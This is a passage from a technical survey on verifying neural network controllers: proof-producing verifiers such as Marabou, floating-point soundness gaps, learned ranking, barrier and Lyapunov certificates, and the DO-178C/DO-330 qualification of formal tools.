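The table gives averages before and after both steps. A proof vector is the list of multipliers for one leaf or one lemma.

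| Benchmark | Units with two or more phases | Proof vectors | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.3 s → 0.1 s |
| Wine classification | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 7.8 s |
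| Digit recognition | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |

These averages leave out any query that one of the compared versions failed to solve, so the hardest proofs are missing. The number of vectors can also be misleading. The digit network in the last row needs fewer vectors than ACAS Xu, but each takes about 200 times as long to check, at least partly because a larger network has more equations and so longer vectors. Isac and colleagues included every benchmark from the annual verifier competition on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well, and none of these networks is large.

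### Checkers written in proof assistants

Marabou has its own checker, but *Neural Network Verification Is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker could therefore make the same kind of rounding error as the verifier.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Their version calculates with exact fractions, and they used Imandra to prove that its core is sound. An auditor who uses it no longer has to trust Marabou's arithmetic or that of the C++ checker. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed support for bound-tightening lemmas as future work for a checker of this kind. This is a serious gap because the lemmas keep the trees small.

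Someone also has to translate the network file into equations. A mistake in that step gives a correct proof about the wrong network, just as a faulty parser can give a correct certificate for the wrong model. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces this risk by defining the network inside the proof assistant Lean. It uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it, so there is no separate translation to trust. An outside verifier can supply bounds or other intermediate results, which TorchLean checks against this definition before using them.

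### The fastest verifiers

Verifiers that handle larger networks mostly use bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds through the network, as PANDA does. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the line through its two end points. That line is at most 1 on this interval, which proves the claim about the single unit without any split.

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier cuts the input region into smaller boxes or fixes the phase of a unit, then tries again (*Closing the Loop*). A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of these pieces at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading tool of this type.

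That tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 neural network verification competition and verified 1,982 properties in the main track. The benchmarks include a network with 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* requires a counterexample when a tool reports a violation. It does not require a proof when a tool reports that a property holds, and calls such proofs "a longer term goal". A tool loses 150 points for a wrong "holds" and gains 10 for a correct answer. But if tools disagree, the organisers treat "holds" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

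So a wrong "holds" answer can earn points if nobody finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs and reports "holds" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, and SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main track. The benchmarks include networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find. These could expose such errors, but the organisers have not yet decided whether to use known answers as the ground truth.

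Vibecheck, the tool in second place, illustrates the case for proofs. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. That is encouraging, but good results on the benchmarks don't guarantee a correct answer for the next controller. If each answer came with a proof, users could check it regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

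Proofs for fast verifiers exist in research. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, argue that bugs are inevitable in tools of more than 20,000 lines of code, and present a way to generate and check proofs. Two of the three researchers also develop NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition. Isac and colleagues consider bound propagation harder to certify than Marabou's original method, because the proof also has to justify each straight line that the verifier put in place of a curved or bent function. This is easy for a single ReLU, since the checker only has to compare values at −1, 0 and 1, but repeating it for every unit in every piece takes work.

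### Why size returns

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions is NP-complete, because a network can encode a Boolean formula. The competition has a benchmark made of such networks.

The encoding can give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "a or b or not c", a unit computes ReLU(c − a − b). If all the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first output subtracts all these values from 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, a second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0.

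"No such input" then means that the formula is unsatisfiable. Isac and colleagues noted in 2022 that a method that gave every such answer a proof of polynomial length would show that NP = coNP. The proofs in use can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports this for Marabou, whose proof size depends heavily on the number of case splits. *PICID* (2025) tries to reduce the search by using the proof from each refuted case, inside the verifier, to identify other cases that must fail for the same reason.

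A cell model also needs a separate proof for each action it excludes from each cell. Nobody seems to have produced such a collection of proofs, so the totals below are only estimates. They use the 52.5 million VerticalCAS queries and assume eight bytes per multiplier and networks the size of ACAS Xu's, for which Marabou's encoding has about 605 equations. They slightly overstate the number of proofs because the network always gives some advisory, so roughly one query in nine must yield an input instead of a proof.

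| Assumed proof for each query | Proof vectors | Storage, at most | Checking on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single vector | 52.5 million | 250 GB | 2 hours |
| average ACAS Xu proof, minimised | 2.8 trillion | 13 petabytes | 13 years |
| average ACAS Xu proof, original | 16 trillion | 77 petabytes | 110 years |

The actual time is probably much closer to the estimate in the first row. The ACAS Xu queries cover large regions of the input space, whereas in a small cell most units have only one possible phase. ReluVal averaged less than 0.4 milliseconds per VerticalCAS query, so few of those queries can have needed a long search. Even the computation in the second row would take about five days on a thousand processors.

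The six-variable model has 10¹² cells. If the controller has five actions and the model excludes four of them in each cell, checking one vector per exclusion would take almost 19 years on one processor, even at the speed in the first row. The modeller could use a single proof to exclude an action from a block of neighbouring cells, but a larger block leaves more phases open, and the proof may need many more splits.

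### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

All these proofs treat the network as a function over the real numbers. Isac and colleagues (2025) state that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation and that modelling any specific implementation remains a challenge for the field. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits.

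*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ to show that the order of addition can change a computed sum. In double precision, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation. If the machine rounds this down to 2⁵³ and then subtracts 2⁵³, the result is 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1, the result is 1. A controller that brakes when the sum is at least 1 would brake only in the second case, even with the same weights and input. The software library and the hardware usually determine the order of additions, and most developers never see it.

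Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem affects real verifiers. They took a trained network that a complete verifier (one that, in theory, always reaches the right answer) had declared robust around certain inputs, and their method efficiently found nearby inputs that the network got wrong. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights led an incomplete verifier, one based on looser bounds, to wrong results. The first result matters more for an honest developer, since nobody had designed the network to fail. The second matters for an auditor because a developer could build a sum like the one above into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well on the auditor's machine and differently on the vehicle's.

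In a network that wasn't built to exploit rounding, the errors are tiny and change the action only where two scores nearly tie, which happens along every boundary between two actions. If a boundary runs through a cell, the model already allows both actions there, so rounding does no harm. The danger is in cells that a boundary just misses, where the verifier correctly excludes an action in exact arithmetic but the deployed network may still choose it near the cell's edge. There are probably few such cells, but a single missing transition can make a safety verdict wrong.

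The competition's organisers had the same difficulty with counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. For 2026, they ran each counterexample on a fixed version of one software library. The input now had to meet the conditions exactly, and an output that missed the conditions by up to 0.0001 no longer counted against tools that had answered "holds". They concede that this makes the results reproducible, but that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

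### What the remedies cover

The Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect its check of the proof. This is especially useful for a leaf such as the active case of the single unit, which ends in 0 < 0 and so leaves no margin for rounding error. But the theorem is still about real numbers, so it does not account for rounding when the network runs. The checker must also read the weights correctly. A weight displayed as 0.1 in single precision is about 0.1000000015, and a checker that uses 0.1 checks a slightly different network.

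**Sound rounding in the verifier.** A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors never make a bound too tight. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does this on ordinary processors, but its developers do not guarantee it on graphics processors, which the fast tools depend on. *No Soundness in the Real World* objects that even a verifier that rounds this way bounds the full-precision network, which is the wrong network to verify.

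The three-number sum illustrates the objection. If the verifier adds in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it encloses the first step between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 and the result between 0 and 2, which covers both possible answers. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, no step needs rounding, so the verifier reports exactly 1, which is the correct sum in real numbers but not what a vehicle computes if it adds in the first order.

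**A safety margin.** The modeller can require the proof to exclude an action by a margin. Suppose the verifier proves that braking scores at least 0.001 below the best action everywhere in the cell. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by no more than 0.0005, the deployed network can't choose to brake there. Standard error bounds for sums hold for any order of addition. For 50 single-precision terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.00003. Later layers can amplify this error, so the modeller also has to carry the bound through the network.

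This adds a few transitions to the model, in cells where the score for braking comes within 0.001 of the highest score, and the model remains an over-approximation. It seems the most practical remedy for a small controller. It covers changes in the order of operations but not a library's switch to lower precision, since the error bound assumes a particular precision. The auditor now needs evidence for the error bound as well as for the exclusion.

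**Verifying the quantized network.** Small vehicles often run a quantized network, which stores its weights as small whole numbers, typically of eight bits, with a scale factor. A proof about the original network does not cover the quantized one. Suppose a controller brakes when 0.3x is at least 0.25, and quantization in steps of 0.25 turns the weight 0.3 into 0.25. At x = 0.9 the original computes 0.27 and brakes, while the quantized version computes 0.225 and does not. Eight bits give much finer steps, but the resulting errors are still far larger than floating-point errors.

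The better approach is to verify the quantized network itself. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order as long as the total fits into the available bits, so the three-number problem disappears. However, the network rounds its intermediate results to a few bits after each layer. This rounding has a separate step for every possible value, whereas a ReLU has only two phases. A verifier has to either model these steps or enclose the rounding in bounds that make the result looser. The proof also has to cover overflow and the conversion of sensor readings into whole numbers. It applies to only one quantized version, so a developer who quantizes the network again for a different chip needs a new proof.

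**Running the deployed program on every input.** A controller that rounds its inputs to cell centres, like Bak and Tran's version of ACAS Xu, needs only one run per cell. For VerticalCAS, that would be 653,600 cells for each of nine networks, or about 5.9 million runs. The auditor can run the deployed program on the deployed hardware for each input and record the action. This requires no proof about ReLU units and no assumption about rounding inside the network. The record holds for that program on that hardware, provided the same input always gives the same output. On some parallel hardware, the output can vary because the order of additions can change between runs. If the recorded table fits into memory, the developer can avoid this problem by installing it in place of the network.

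## Learned invariants and ranking functions as certificates

A neural network separate from the controller can also serve as the certificate. The controller maps the vehicle's state to an action, while the certificate network maps the state to a number, such as a rank. The certificate network never runs on the vehicle. If its training goes wrong, the checker rejects it and the vehicle's behavior does not change.

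### Two conditions on a network

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to verify hardware designs against LTL formulas. As in zero-knowledge model checking, an automaton reads each run of the model. Some of the automaton's states are marked, and a run violates the formula if the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it.

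The certificate consists of a small network for each automaton state and a threshold κ. Together the networks assign a whole number V(s, q) to every pair of a model state s and an automaton state q. The checker tests two conditions:

1. V(s, q₀) ≤ κ for every initial state s, where q₀ is the automaton's first state.
2. If V(s, q) ≤ κ and the pair (s, q) can step to (s′, q′), then V(s′, q′) ≤ V(s, q). If q is marked, V(s′, q′) must be lower by at least 1.

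The pairs at or below the threshold form an invariant, because every run starts there and the number never rises. Each step from a marked state lowers the number, which has a lowest value in a finite model, so no run can visit marked states infinitely often. The conditions do not apply to pairs above the threshold.

For a pure safety property, the automaton moves to a marked state at the first violation and stays there. The number cannot fall forever, so every pair containing that state must lie above the threshold, and the certificate amounts to an ordinary invariant.

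### A counter that has to reach 60

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a six-bit counter c that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step and wraps from 63 back to 0. Signal a is on while c is below 60, and signal b is on when c is exactly 60. The formula requires b to come on eventually and a to stay on until then. The automaton has three states, which we can call "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated". "Violated" is marked, and so is "waiting", because a run that waits forever also breaks the formula.

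| Automaton state | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | … | c = 60 | c = 61 to 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (marked) | 61 | 60 | 59 | … | 1 | outside the invariant |
| satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 |
| violated (marked) | outside | outside | outside | … | outside | outside |

A run's rank starts at 61 and decreases by 1 at each step. When c is 60, the automaton reads b and moves to "satisfied", where the rank stays at 0 while the counter cycles forever.

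The formula 61 − c gives the correct ranks for "waiting" up to c = 60, but with a threshold of 61 it would also place c = 61 inside the invariant. From there the automaton moves to "violated", where the rank would have to fall forever. No other linear function works, since a function that falls from c = 0 to c = 1 is lower still at c = 61. A network can solve this with a switch that adds 100 when c is at least 61. The last three values then become 100, 99 and 98, all above the threshold. The networks of Giacobbe and colleagues have this structure, with some units calculating linear functions of the model's variables and others switching them on or off.

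### Learning from counterexamples

A learner and a checker take turns to find the weights. The learner proposes weights and a threshold that satisfy the conditions on a list of examples, which is empty at first. The checter uses a solver to search the whole model for an initial state or transition that breaks a condition. If the solver finds a counterexample, the checker adds it to the list and the learner tries again. If no weights fit the list, the program adds a unit to the network, up to a limit of five attempts. The certificate is complete when the solver proves that no counterexample exists. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses the name "neural proofs" for this combination of a proof rule, a network trained on samples and a solver that extends the result to all states.

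Giacobbe and colleagues use Gurobi, a program for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, as their learner. All weights are therefore whole numbers, and rounding does not affect the certificate. Gurobi failed to return a result in 13% of cases, for reasons including memory faults and numerical mismatches. These failures can leave the user without an answer, but they cannot produce a false verdict. The user still has to trust the solver, the program that translates the hardware design and the program that builds the automaton.

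### Results on 634 hardware tasks

The tasks come from eleven textbook-style designs, including a display controller and a serial transmitter. Each tool had five hours per task. The table shows how many tasks each tool completed, with three model checkers from the hardware competition for comparison.

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv | ric3 | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
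| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Safety and liveness combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

On safety tasks, neural certificates at best match the existing tools. The new method and its fastest competitor both finished within a second on 80% of the tasks. However, the new method did not solve 16 tasks that nuXmv and abc completed, all from one design that generates timing signals for a data bus.

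The method's advantage appears when a proof needs ranks. On the liveness tasks, it was faster than the best competitor 66% of the time and at least ten times faster 46% of the time. On the combined tasks, it was at least a hundred times faster in 43% of cases, and in 18% every other tool timed out. Some of its failures come from the learner, since replacing Gurobi with the slower solver Z3 raised the overall completion rate from 87% to 96%.

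Many of the eleven designs are built around counters, which suit this method particularly well. With a longer count, a symbolic model checker must take more steps, but the formula for the ranks barely changes. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other workloads, and none of their designs contains a neural controller.

### A formula in place of a table

If the counter had 42 bits and had to reach four trillion, a table of ranks would need 3 × 2⁴² entries, or about 13 trillion. The networks would still need only about seven numbers, which fit into 50 bytes.

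This saving makes the certificate harder to check. The checker can verify a table by comparing two numbers for each transition, but for a network it has to prove that the second condition holds for all transitions without listing them. This proof requires a solver query with the same exponential worst case as the transition check for a witness circuit, and a larger network generally makes the query harder.

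As with BDDs and witness circuits, the formula stays short only if the ranks follow a pattern. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), the liveness-only predecessor of this method, notes that a large enough network could act as a lookup table over the whole state space, but calls this impractical for all but toy cases. Both methods therefore use tiny networks, and when they fail to find one that fits, the user learns nothing about the property. Tiny networks cannot exist for every true verdict unless the complexity classes that limit witness circuits collapse.

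### Claims that some path exists

Both conditions apply to every transition, so these certificates prove LTL formulas but not the CTL formula AG EF restart. Automata of this kind accept or reject one execution at a time, so they do not cover all of CTL, although *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) includes it among the logics they cover.

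For such formulas, each state needs only one successor with a lower rank. Researchers have extended this weaker rank condition to programs with infinitely many states. *Efficient CTL Verification via Horn Constraints Solving* (2016) translates a CTL formula into statements of the form "for every state there is a successor such that…" and a requirement that certain ranks cannot fall forever. *CTL\* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses* (2024) extends the approach to CTL\*, a logic that contains both CTL and LTL. Neither paper represents the invariants or ranks as neural networks.

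*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an operator wants to know. In its two-player games, the rank must fall by at least 1 after every possible opponent move and after at least one of the player's moves. For the docking vehicle, the operator would be the player, and the uncertainty about the vehicle's exact speed would be the opponent. The certificate would then show that the operator can bring the vehicle back whatever its speed within the cell. The method uses polynomial ranks and only covers reaching a target. Nobody appears to have published a neural certificate for a formula like AG EF restart, although a second network that picks the successor would be a natural way to build one.

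### Barrier functions

The same idea works when the state consists of real numbers, without needing a grid of cells as a model. A barrier function B serves as the invariant. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) states three conditions: B is positive in every unsafe state, B is zero or negative in every initial state, and wherever B is zero, it decreases as the system moves. For a run that starts in an initial state to become unsafe, B would have to rise above zero, and the third condition prevents that.

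Suppose the docking vehicle is at distance x with closing speed v, and contact at more than 0.1 metres per second counts as a crash. One possible barrier function is B = v − 0.1 − 0.5x, which is positive when the vehicle is too fast for its distance. At the station x is 0, so B is positive in every crash. If the vehicle starts five metres away at no more than 0.2 metres per second, B starts at −2.4 or less. Since x shrinks at rate v, B changes at the vehicle's acceleration plus 0.5v. The third condition therefore requires the vehicle to decelerate at more than 0.5v wherever B = 0. At one metre per second, that is more than 0.5 metres per second squared.

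This turns a claim about the closed loop at all future times into a claim about the network's output along one line, which a neural network verifier can check. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, similarly splits its proof into a property of the network and a separate proof, in a formal system, that any controller with that property is safe. It stresses that checking a network in isolation cannot show that the closed loop remains safe over time.

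Here B is a formula that a person can write down, but for more complicated systems, researchers train a network to represent it. Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the proof into the training by calculating the training error from guaranteed bounds over whole regions instead of from sample points, so an error of zero proves all three conditions. With networks of about ten neurons, they found barrier functions for all 13 of their benchmark systems. The largest had nine variables and took about a second on average. However, none of these systems has a neural controller, and the proof comes from the training program itself. An auditor should have a separate program check the finished network, because otherwise the user has to trust a complicated tool's verdict without an independent check.

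A control barrier function gives a weaker guarantee: from every state in some set, at least one permitted action keeps the system inside the set. It does not show that a particular controller chooses such an action, so proving it valid does not by itself verify a neural controller. It is useful for a safety filter, which overrides the controller when necessary. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) checked a control barrier network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers, timed out on the same network. On a network with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took more than ten minutes.

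### Lyapunov functions

Engineers prove progress with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every run. It corresponds to a rank, but its values are real numbers, which can fall forever without reaching zero, as in 1, ½, ¼, … A Lyapunov function alone therefore shows that the vehicle keeps getting closer to the station, but not that it arrives.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out a small region around the target. It proves that every run from a larger region enters the small one in finite time. If every state in the small region counts as docked, this proves AF docked for the vehicle.

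Lyapunov functions also remove the spurious loops of a cell model. A table that gives the whole cell d2 one rank cannot show the progress of a slow vehicle inside it. If the rank is the distance, it falls at every step, so the cell does not need to be split.

### Results for neural controllers

Li and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov network together, then check the conditions with an extended version of α,β-CROWN. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) treats systems with random disturbances and proves that, with at least a given probability, the controller reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Its controller and certificate networks each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The times for Li and colleagues cover only the check, while those for Badings and colleagues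 include training the certificate.

| Source | State variables | What the certificate proves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 | runs reach a small region around the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | 4 (pole on a cart) | runs reach a small region around the target | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 6 (drone in a plane) | runs never leave a given set | 58 hours |
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | success with probability 99.9999% | 1 to 3 minutes |
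| Badings and colleagues | 3 | success with probability 99.99% or 99.9999% | 7 to 8 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | success with probability 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

dReal needed between two minutes and eleven hours for the two-variable systems of Li and colleagues, and it returned no answer for the cart. A faster verifier has therefore moved the limit, but only by a few variables. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues could prove only an invariant, not progress.

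Li and colleagues also trained a controller for a drone with twelve variables. More than a million simulated runs all reached the target, yet a longer search could often find points where the Lyapunov condition fails. The controller may well be good, but its network is not a valid certificate. They mark such results separately, and an auditor needs to look for that distinction, because a paper can report a "success rate" of 100% whether the evidence is a proof, a failed search for counterexamples, or simulation. They also found that two earlier methods had mishandled a basic condition, so the system would not stay at the supposed target and the methods' convergence guarantees were unsound.

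Verification was still difficult in 2026. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height, a system with three variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as the main challenge in training such functions. Simple interval bounds are often too loose to be useful over a large region, and exact solvers do not scale. The paper proposes tighter bounds based on the function's curvature, which require more computation per region but leave fewer regions to examine.

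Both methods in the table may change the controller during training. The certificate then applies only to the final network, so the developer has to deploy that one.

### Certificates under random disturbances

The certificate of Badings and colleagues is a positive function that is at most 1 in every initial state and falls on average at each step until the vehicle reaches its goal. Proving a success probability of 99% requires the function to be at least 100 in every unsafe state. A positive quantity that starts at or below 1 and falls on average has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, so the vehicle has at most a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state.

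For a probability bound of 99.9999%, the function must rise to a million between the initial and the unsafe states. A network that steep is hard to verify because its value can change greatly between neighbouring points. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their numerical examples, this lets the checker use a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

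*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends certificates of this kind to systems that change continuously instead of in steps. Its examples include a pendulum that a neural controller balances under random disturbances.

### Cells inside the checker

The program that checks a learned certificate often divides the state space into regions, even though the certificate itself no longer lists cells. Vertovec and colleagues split a region whenever their bounds are too loose to decide whether the certificate's conditions hold there. For one network with two layers of 64 units, they examined 3,026,098 regions in 36 minutes, more than four times the number of cells in the VerticalCAS grid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) divides the space into the regions where a ReLU barrier network is linear, and listing these regions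 takes most of the running time.

Badings and colleagues evaluate their conditions at the centre of each cell. This is sound because they also use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose the certificate's value falls by 0.3 from the centre of a cell, and the constant implies that the fall from any other point in the cell differs from this by at most 0.2. The value then falls by at least 0.1 from every point in the cell.

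These regions are easier to handle than the cells of a finite-state model. The checker needs no transitions between them, can process each one separately and then discard it, and needs small regions only where a condition is close to failing. If its bounds are too loose, it returns no verdict instead of a wrong one. But the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, which helps explain why the proofs in the table cover at most six variables.

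The auditor must also trust the program that did the splitting, or repeat its work. The weights of a Lyapunov network may fit in a small file, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the conditions hold everywhere. A complete record would need a proof for each region, like the Marabou proofs for individual cells.

All of these proofs depend on the plant model. The barrier condition for the docking vehicle assumes that the vehicle decelerates exactly as commanded, and the proofs of Li and colleagues assume that the controller reacts continuously, while a deployed controller acts at intervals. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) avoids a plant model by training certificate networks on a finite number of recorded trajectories, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

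## Avionics certification: what an auditor could accept

The authority that has to approve a vehicle may not accept a certificate that convinces an engineer. Civil aviation is a useful case because it already has detailed rules about evidence that software tools produce. The main document, DO-178C, sorts airborne software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). As Cofer (2015) explains in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and lets the developer choose how to meet them.

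Formal proof can meet some certification objectives for conventional software. A supplement called DO-333 lets applicants claim credit for such proofs without first justifying them as an alternative method. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced unit tests of safety-critical code with proofs, starting with the A400M, A380 and A350 programmes.

### What a tool has to show

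A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step of the certification process and nobody verifies its output. The applicant must then show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. The work required depends on the damage an error in the tool could do. Cofer's table lists five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the most demanding.

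| Software level | Tool produces part of the airborne software | Verification tool whose result also justifies skipping other work | Verification tool used only for its own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A model checker that confirms AG not crash would normally belong in the last column. If the developer also used its verdict to drop other verification work, such as a series of robustness tests, it would belong in the middle column.

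At level 5, the applicant describes what the tool does from a user's point of view and runs test cases to show that it behaves as described. At level 4 and stricter levels, the tool's own development must meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software.

Level 5 requires less than most formal methods researchers expect. A model checker with a rare bug could pass every test case and qualify. DO-333 requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never asserts that a property is true when it may not be, but this requirement doesn't extend to the program that implements the method. The usual evidence of soundness is a peer-reviewed paper. Cofer doesn't want stricter requirements, because they would discourage people from using formal tools at all, but he concedes that the evidence DO-330 requires is poorly matched to the right way to establish confidence in such tools.

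The requirement that a verification method be sound could be hard to meet for a neural controller. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concludes from industrial practice that soundness should extend to floating-point computations. Most network verifiers assume real-number arithmetic, so an authority could reasonably ask whether their method is sound for the deployed network.

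### The cost of qualifying a large tool

*Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) reports that it took two to three person-months to qualify Alt-Ergo, a solver of roughly 10,000 lines that Airbus used to verify C code for the A350. The qualification package included about 600 tests and 65 pages describing the qualified modules, and the developers had to disable every feature the package did not cover. The work has to be redone for each new version. Tinelli considers the traditional process infeasible for the major solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines.

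New versions are a particular problem for research tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software model checker, warns that the tool may need requalification after every release that changes its capabilities.

Certificates can let an applicant avoid qualifying the model checker, because DO-330 exempts a tool whose output is verified. If a separate checker confirms each certificate, the applicant can qualify that checker and change the model checker freely. Running two model checkers and comparing their answers is less promising. Cofer asks whether either would still need qualification and answers "Probably".

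AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* says that DO-330 can be applied outside aviation, so the maker of a docking vehicle could follow it too.

### Kind 2, qualified both ways

Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA, with encouragement from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), commissioned a trial. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the study, in which the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker, from 2014 to 2016. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. The team also had Kind 2 generate proof certificates and investigated qualifying the program that checks them instead of Kind 2.

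Both routes looked feasible. But a certification authority grants credit only within a real project that needs approval, so the study could not determine whether an authority would accept either package.

*Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, by Mebsout and Tinelli, explains how Kind 2's certificates work. Kind 2 proves safety properties of programs in Lustre, a language for control software. Its certificate is a number k and a formula that implies the property and can be proved by k-induction. A separate solver, CVC4, confirms this and produces a formal proof, which a small checker then checks. The checker has 5,300 lines of C++ and relies on 444 lines of proof rules.

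The certificate concerns Kind 2's internal version of the program, so a translation error could make it a proof about something other than the original program. As a safeguard, the team also used the translator from JKind, a model checker written by other people in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proves that the two translations, given the same inputs, always agree on whether the property holds, and it produces a separate certificate for this proof. This check would still miss an error that both translators share.

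Mebsout and Tinelli tested the method on benchmarks that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. They produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of them, and a full proof including the translation for about 60%. The whole process took at most about ten times as long as model checking alone. Simplifying the certificates first helped, and in one case Kind 2 could drop 236 of 243 auxiliary invariants. On three harder models in Tinelli's preliminary results, a solver took about two and a half to three times as long to check the certificate as Kind 2 took to find the verdict.

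CVC4 could not yet justify every proof step, so it filled the gaps with a rule that derives any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli called this a temporary limitation, but according to Kind 2's online documentation, *Proof Certificates*, proofs still contain such holes by default. An option makes the holes smaller but the proofs orders of magnitude larger. According to the same documentation, the checker's return code is 0 even if the translation proof is missing. The only sign is that the word "success" appears once instead of three times, so an auditor's script that reads only the return code would miss the omission.

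The requirements for a qualified checker would therefore have to say that it rejects proofs with holes or missing parts, since being small does not ensure that it does.

### Neural networks in the cockpit

Under DO-178C, developers trace source code to requirements and show that the software does nothing beyond those requirements. This doesn't work for a neural network, since no requirement corresponds to an individual weight.

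The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative it calls learning assurance, which covers the training data, the training process and the evidence that a network generalises. Its 2024 concept paper applies to systems that assist a human or work alongside one, and leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it would not cover a controller trained by trial and error that steers without a pilot. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications.

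The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, and recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, whose first version is meant for networks trained before deployment.

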